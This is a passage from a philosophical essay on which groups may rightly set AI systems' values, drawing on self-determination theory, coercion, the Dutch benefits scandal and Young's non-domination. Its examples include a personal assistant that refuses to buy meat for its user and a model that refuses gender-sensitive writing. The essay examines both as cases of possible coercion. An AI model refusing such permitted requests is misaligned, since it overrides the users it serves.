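Even an accurate count of living people reflects past violence. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if not for genocide, and that their values would then carry more weight in any sum of individual views. Giving each people an equal vote would correct part of this, because a people's vote wouldn't shrink with its population, but peoples who did not survive would still have no vote.

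## Where the comparison with peoples and polities fails

Dividing votes among peoples makes sense only if peoples have a claim to govern AI systems in the first place. The argument that they do compares a system's value target with the affairs that a people runs for itself:

1. A people may govern its common affairs without outside rule.
2. The value targets of the AI systems that its members use are among those affairs.
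3. A people may therefore set those value targets.

Only the first step changes for the other units. For instance, a supporter of the all-affected principle would start with everyone affected instead of a people.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Kriebitz and colleagues give that step some support by describing communities that demand a part in decisions about how AI represents their culture. But foreign novels also represent the Sámi, and hardly anyone thinks the Sámi parliaments have the right to edit them. It is much easier to defend giving the Sámi a say over Sámi schools. So the strength of the second step depends largely on whether an AI system is more like a school or a novel, and the answer differs between systems.

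Caputo prefers to compare models with judges, because both apply general rules to cases that nobody foresaw. This fits a chatbot better than a comparison with a parliament does. But a judge in Nairobi applies Kenyan law, which Kenyan institutions made, and someone who compares a model with a judge still has to say whose law the model should apply.

### Systems that people can decline

Norwegian law binds everyone in Norway, whether or not they like it, but people can stop using a chatbot they dislike. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine how much this difference matters through the example of a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the norms its makers gave it. The assistant doesn't command its user to be a vegetarian, so its makers claim no authority over her, but they may still coerce her by restricting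 what she can do. Whether they do depends on her alternatives. If she can easily buy the meat herself or use another assistant, they coerce her no more than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. But if the assistant that refuses to buy meat were the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, she would have a real complaint.

Steingrüber and Baum list four claims that someone must prove in order to defend a democratic choice of norms, over a choice by experts, as a way to prevent wrongful coercion:

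1. A system's norms can coerce its users.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. Experts who choose the norms cannot prevent or justify it.

They find problems with all four. They argue against the second and fourth by pointing out that experts could use a rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness". The developer multiplies an action's score on each moral view by the probability that the view is correct, then adds up the results. Suppose the developer gives a 30% chance to a view on which buying meat scores −10 and a 70% chance to one on which it scores +2. Buying meat then scores 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 2 = −1.6. If refusing scores 0, the assistant refuses, although its developer thinks that buying meat is probably fine. The calculation gives the developer a reason for its choice, but much less of one to a customer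 who would have used different probabilities.

The third claim faces a problem similar to the boundary problem, since people can reasonably reject the voting rules that are supposed to justify the result. What everyone does accept may also be too little to guide a system. Several assistants with different norms would prevent coercion even if experts had written all the norms.

This argument is strong for a chatbot at home, but Steingrüber and Baum's examples concern users, and in many serious cases the person affected is not the user. A benefits office may choose among ten vendors while the person claiming benefits has no choice. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare-benefit claims for checks, and for some years the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair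 in January 2021. Those parents could not have applied to a different tax authority, and more competition among software companies would not have helped them.

Pupils are in a similar position, because the law makes them attend school and the school picks the tutor. Employees have somewhat more freedom. Steingrüber and Baum, whose test is whether people can go elsewhere "without much ado", mention a model that won't write in gender-sensitive language. A press officer whose employer requires her to use that model can resign, but few people would say she can do so without much ado.

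Such uses are common in government. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites a 2020 report that surveyed AI use across 142 US federal departments, agencies and subagencies. It also cites work on automated eligibility decisions made without comprehensible reasons and with too little on record for a court to review. Some laws cover private decisions that people can't easily avoid. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit before an employer may use an automated hiring tool. Such an audit looks for discrimination, but a tool can treat every group alike and still follow priorities that none of them chose.

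Even someone who is free to switch may find little difference between systems. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people who write with AI tend to converge in style even when they use models from different companies. Similar style does not prove similar values, but Steingrüber and Baum's remedy works only if the alternatives differ on what the user cares about. They therefore want safeguards against uniform alignment as well as monopoly.

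### Room for many models

Unlike a people claiming territory, a group that wants its own value target doesn't usually have to take anything away from its neighbours. Danzig could not belong to Germany and Poland at once. A territory normally has one legal order, although countries such as India and Lebanon apply different family laws to different religious communities. But a resident of Brussels can use a Flemish, a Moroccan and a Catholic chatbot on the same phone.

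Cost and a shortage of text may prevent minority communities from building their own foundation models. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, say that training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes more text than most minority languages have, and conclude that this puts it permanently beyond these communities' reach. They also cite a benchmark on which even the best models did far worse in some African languages than in English, with 57.0% correct in Yoruba and 80.7% in English.

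"Permanently" is too strong, since developers have already built a model from scratch for Luganda, a major language of Uganda, and released it under an open licence (*Pearl-Chat*, 2026). They report that it gets grammatical agreement right 98.5% of the time, against 48.2% for a version that skipped the first stage of training. These are the developers' own tests of language, though, and they don't show that the model could advise a doctor or teach chemistry. A community that needs those abilities will probably have to adapt a larger model, as the Thomson team did with Qwen.

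Abiri and Towfigh themselves mention a proposal by Feng and colleagues in which one base model draws on a pool of smaller models, each trained on the knowledge and norms of one community. This would make it much cheaper to give each community its own value target. It would also bring back some of the scarcity, because whoever maintains the base model makes choices for every community in the pool. If the maintainer drops a language from the training data, twenty communities may lose out at once.

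Groups with separate models are also subject to shared decisions. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court held that the licences for wind farms on the Fosen peninsula violated the rights of Sámi reindeer herders. If the energy ministry had used an AI system to compare sites, the herders could have run a second system that gave more weight to winter pasture, but there would still have been only one licensing decision. The second system would have helped them argue their case. To protect the pasture, they would have needed influence over the ministry's system or the decision itself.

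### A perfect match from abroad

Suppose a foreign company studies Kenyans so carefully that its system for clinics ranks patients exactly as Kenyans would choose to rank them after a national debate. No Kenyan could complain that the system has the wrong values. The company would resemble Stilz's benevolent monarch.

Stilz thinks people can govern themselves without voting. On her view, even a monarch's subjects can be self-determining if they freely accept monarchy as their way of making decisions, his decisions are reasonable expressions of commitments they share, and they have some way to revoke his authority, such as a procedure for amending the constitution. She adds that justice often requires votes anyway, because equal votes affirm people's equal standing. Kenyans could therefore authorise a foreign company to write the rules for their clinics, but on this view they could not govern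 themselves through a company whose authority they had never given and could not take back.

A match between a system's values and a people's values holds at a particular time. Control is the power to choose the system's rules or who writes them, and revision is the power to change those rules later. Accountability means that the company has to give reasons, answer complaints and face consequences if it does badly. Suppose most Kenyans now want clinics to break ties in favour of the young, and in three years most want a lottery. A company that follows opinion closely will switch, but Kenyans would depend on it to notice the change and go along with it, and they could do nothing if a new owner refused. Control doesn't guarantee a match either, because a parliament may settle on a compromise that was nobody's first choice.

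Philosophers in the republican tradition think that this dependence is itself a loss of freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines freedom as not depending on another's will, so a slave is unfree even if his master never interferes. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI companies and argues that users need some "counter-control" over them. Taken strictly, the idea is too broad, since people depend on others' choices whenever they buy anything. A country that imports its aspirin does not seem dominated by the manufacturer if a dozen other firms sell aspirin. Kenyans' dependence on the company becomes a serious problem if the clinics cannot change supplier.

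Abiri makes a related distinction between alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, and legitimacy, which concerns what gives someone the right to set them. His example is social media. Platforms let far more people publish, but the public still came to question why a few companies should make the rules. Meta set up an Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions and publishes reasons. In Abiri's view, such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot explain why the company should hold the power at all.

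Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that someone exercises power rightfully. Researchers can study this belief with surveys, but people can accept power too easily. In the Global Dialogues, many participants trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, but that trust doesn't give chatbots a better right to rule. Stilz's requirement of a way to revoke authority is more useful here because it doesn't depend on how people feel about a system.

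Software that predicts people's opinions makes it easier to match those opinions, and easier to mistake the match for a decision. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali 2024) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote statements meant to represent participants' views on abortion policy, and 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But two people whose views a model captures perfectly may still want opposite laws. Lazar and Manuali think such tools can help public debate but should not replace fair and transparent procedures, which people need to reconcile competing interests.

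Buyers often cannot check whether a model's values match their own. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that companies market "value-aligned" products to governments around the world, and that one parliament chose Anthropic's model because of the company's own claim that its method made the model value-aligned. A legislature that relies on such a claim has not chosen the model's values or confirmed that it shares them.

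### Values that AI helps to form

People who use an AI system every day may come to think differently because of it, whereas in the argument from peoples, a group's values exist before the system does and the system should follow them.

Abiri and Towfigh call their version of this worry epistemic subordination, meaning that a model makes the majority's way of knowing the default and treats every other way as a deviation. They describe this happening in three stages. First, developers train the model on internet text, which comes from dominant languages and cultures. Training then compresses the text into billions of numbers, so nobody can find and remove a particular assumption afterwards. Finally, alignment changes the model's outputs but not what they call its "epistemic foundation".

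Abiri and Towfigh argue that the law protects minorities mainly by giving them spaces of their own, such as religious schools and classes in a minority language, where the minority selects the materials. A school can fill its library with books it approves of, but if it uses an AI-assisted curriculum, it brings in a model whose defaults come from elsewhere. What Kymlicka calls external protections do little when the group's own teachers bring in the outside influence, perhaps without noticing. They therefore want the law to regulate how developers train models. They note that the EU's AI Act requires suitable training data for high-risk systems, but as a matter of product safety.

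Their account of training is too fatalistic. The Thomson team's results suggest that later training can substantially change at least what a model says about politics, and a school can give a model approved texts to work from or not use a model at all. Their point about selection holds up better, because a librarian can read a book before buying it, but no teacher can read every answer a model might give.

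It is uncertain how much AI changes people's values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas. For the second of three dilemmas, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The others read a fixed text made from the same models' output. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their values.

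Compared with the readers, participants who had talked to a model moved towards values concerned with their own interests, such as achievement, and away from those concerned with other people and tradition. All three models produced this shift, which was about a third to half of a standard deviation. It had almost entirely faded by the next dilemma, and participants' advice did not become detectably more alike. The study shows that a model can influence a judgment while someone is making it, but not that it permanently changes what people value.

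Deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to change people's moral judgments shifted them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. *Technohybridism* (2026) collects similar findings, such as AI suggestions moving Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, but cautions that these studies mostly cover single sessions or limited samples. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models used worldwide may nudge people in collectivist societies towards individualism. Nobody seems to have followed a population through years of heavy AI use.

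Even a small lasting effect would matter, because developers could then measure opinions that their own systems had produced. Suppose 52% of a country wants chatbots to stress family duty in advice about marriage, and the developer sets that default. If the advice wins over 2% of the remaining opponents each year, support will reach 61% after ten years. If the first survey had found 48% instead, the developer would have set the opposite default, and at the same rate 61% would have come to favour stressing personal choice. In both cases the developer could cite a growing majority in favour of its default. It would be worth surveying people before a system arrives and later comparing them with people who rarely use it.

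A defender of the comparison with peoples can reply that politics has the same problem. Norwegian schools teach children to value democracy, and those children grow up to elect the government that runs the schools. Every people's institutions help form its values. The reply is fair, but Norwegians can argue about the curriculum and vote for a party that will change it. They have no such control over training data that a company in California selects. If AI shapes values, a people has more reason to want control over it, and a survey of its current values is a worse substitute for that control.

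### The developer's own freedom

The conclusion that a people may set a value target leaves out the developers who have to build the system. A right against outside rule does not normally include a right to outsiders' work. The Sámi could object if a developer blocked their adapted version of an open model, but it is much less clear that they could order a company in San Francisco to make one.

Developers are not governments, because they cannot tax or imprison anyone, and they are not peoples either. A company's employees share a project, but they join by being hired, and nobody thinks that a common project at work entitles them to rule their customers. Developers do have the freedom of people who form associations. Stilz's point about Harvard's admissions also covers churches and firms, and she extends it to families. Pensioners have an interest in what her child will one day earn, but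 they get no say in whether the child learns the piano or programming. Their interest is protected instead by the rule that no family has the right to leave a child uneducated.

By this reasoning, a Catholic publisher may sell a chatbot that answers as a Catholic would, and atheists have no claim to help write the chatbot's rules. The publisher still may not build anything unjust, such as a tool that screens out Jewish tenants for landlords.

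The largest developers are harder to treat as private clubs. Abiri argues that they set conditions for speech and access to information around the world, though no public has authorised them to. In earlier work he and a co-author called platforms "too public to be fully private". He wants public law to constrain the developers' rulebooks and affected publics to have ways to contest them. A private water company may choose its own staff and suppliers, but it may not cut off customers because of their religion, since they cannot get water elsewhere. A developer's freedom to choose its system's values should similarly shrink as people become less able to avoid the system.

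Developers should keep some freedom even then. If a parliament orders every chatbot to deny that a famine is happening, a developer may refuse and leave the country, whatever its market share. But a right to refuse to build something does not include a right to impose something else. A company that objects to Kenya's rule for breaking ties can decline the contract for the clinics, but it may not take the contract and secretly install its own rule.

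In practice, public bodies get most of their influence as customers, by writing conditions into contracts. This respects developers' freedom, since they can turn a contract down. But it makes a people's control depend on its budget, so developers have more reason to accommodate Germany than the Amis.

### Which units the differences weaken

The developer's freedom weakens the claims of all five units, because none of their theories explains why a particular company must build what the unit wants. AI's influence on values also affects all five, since it makes surveys less trustworthy whether the respondents are Danes, Sámi people, the members of a value profile, a hospital's patients or a sample of humanity. It especially weakens the claims of groups formed by choice, which have little to appeal to besides what their members want. It also undermines attempts to extrapolate humanity's wishes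 from people whom AI has already influenced. On the cultural account, however, a threat to a culture is a reason for the group to have more control.

People's ability to decline an AI system mainly weakens the territorial account and the all-subjected principle. Kant's neighbours need a common authority because they cannot avoid one another, but people who can avoid a chatbot are not bound by it. Cultural claims are weakened less, because a popular chatbot that ridicules Kurdish customs can damage Kurds' standing among their neighbours even if no Kurd uses it. The all-affected principle also remains largely intact, because AI systems affect people who never use them. For the same reason, so do prohibitions on behalf of all humanity that protect third parties. The claims of groups formed by choice are almost unaffected, since these groups rely on members' freedom to leave.

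Many AI models can exist side by side, which weakens any group's claim to be the only one whose values count. This removes the best argument for a single value target for every chatbot in a country, or in the world. It also strengthens the case for cultural groups and groups formed by choice, because they can have their own targets without a territory. These points mostly don't apply when a public body makes one decision for everybody, as with the wind farms at Fosen.

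An AI system can match a group's values without being under the group's control. Any group can give this reply to a developer who says that its system already has the right values. The reply is most awkward for those who speak for humanity, because they have no institution through which people could exercise that control.

### Self-determination as non-domination

Many of these difficulties come from treating each people as the sole ruler of a separate sphere. Young (2005), in *Self-determination as non-domination*, rejected that picture even for peoples. On the usual view, which she calls non-interference, a group is self-determining if it controls a sphere in which outsiders have no authority. But most peoples live among or near others, and what one does affects the rest. A stronger group can dominate a weaker one without interfering in its affairs, by determining the conditions in which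 the weaker group has to act. Young's example is the United States, which seldom tries to interfere in Mexico's government but still constrains its options. Non-interference also does not protect people whom their own group dominates.

Young took Indigenous peoples as her model. Few of them want a state of their own, most live dispersed among other people, and they still want authority over their land and resources as well as their culture. Her alternative has several parts:

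- Outsiders should normally stay out of a group's affairs.
- A group that another's actions harm may demand to negotiate about them.
- Groups that share an environment should settle such disputes and common problems in joint institutions, where they have equal status.
- Those institutions may override a group's decisions to stop it from dominating another group or some of its own members.
- Weak or poor groups should get enough support to pursue their way of life and negotiate effectively.

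She called this arrangement horizontal federalism because groups can deal with one another directly, not only through a central government. Groups need not have identical powers or continuous territories. She applied the idea to Israelis and Palestinians, who would have many local self-governing units, some of them scattered, within a common federation. She offered this as an ideal to help people question their assumptions, not as a peace plan.

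Young's view fits AI better than the idea that each people has its own separate sphere. A developer that withdraws a base model or changes its licence can wreck a Sámi project built on it without touching the Sámi version, much as one country can constrain another without giving it orders. Under a principle of non-interference the Sámi would have no grounds for complaint, but on Young's view they could demand notice, a chance to negotiate and perhaps continued access to the old model. Her last principle also explains why a people can ask for public money for its own model without contradicting its claim to run its own affairs.

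Three kinds of claim still apply despite the differences between AI systems and states. People substantially affected by a system can claim a voice in the rules that others set for them, though not always a vote. They can claim the power to contest those rules before someone other than the developer, which would have helped the Dutch parents. They can also claim alternatives, with the money and technical help needed to make them usable. None of these claims requires a group to rule alone, and given Young's concern with domination inside groups, women and dissenters within a group can make all three.

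Some of Young's critics defend nationalism. *Politics of Difference and Nationalism* argues that her rejection of it is untenable because her own politics already favours group autonomy, which seems to lead to nationalism for Indigenous peoples. This dispute matters little for AI as long as a nation can have its own model without excluding its neighbours.

Levy (2008) raises a more damaging objection in *Self-determination, Non-domination, and Federalism*. He argues that non-domination is a standard for judging decisions and does not determine who has jurisdiction to make them. Suppose that Norway and the Sámi parliaments would each license wind farms fairly, hear every objection and compensate the losers. Neither would dominate anyone, so Young's ideal gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Her joint institutions raise the same problem, because someone has to decide which groups get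 seats and who breaks a tie. People can often leave the question open for chatbots by letting several models coexist, but they cannot do this for a wind farm or a hospital queue, where they still need a theory of who the people are.
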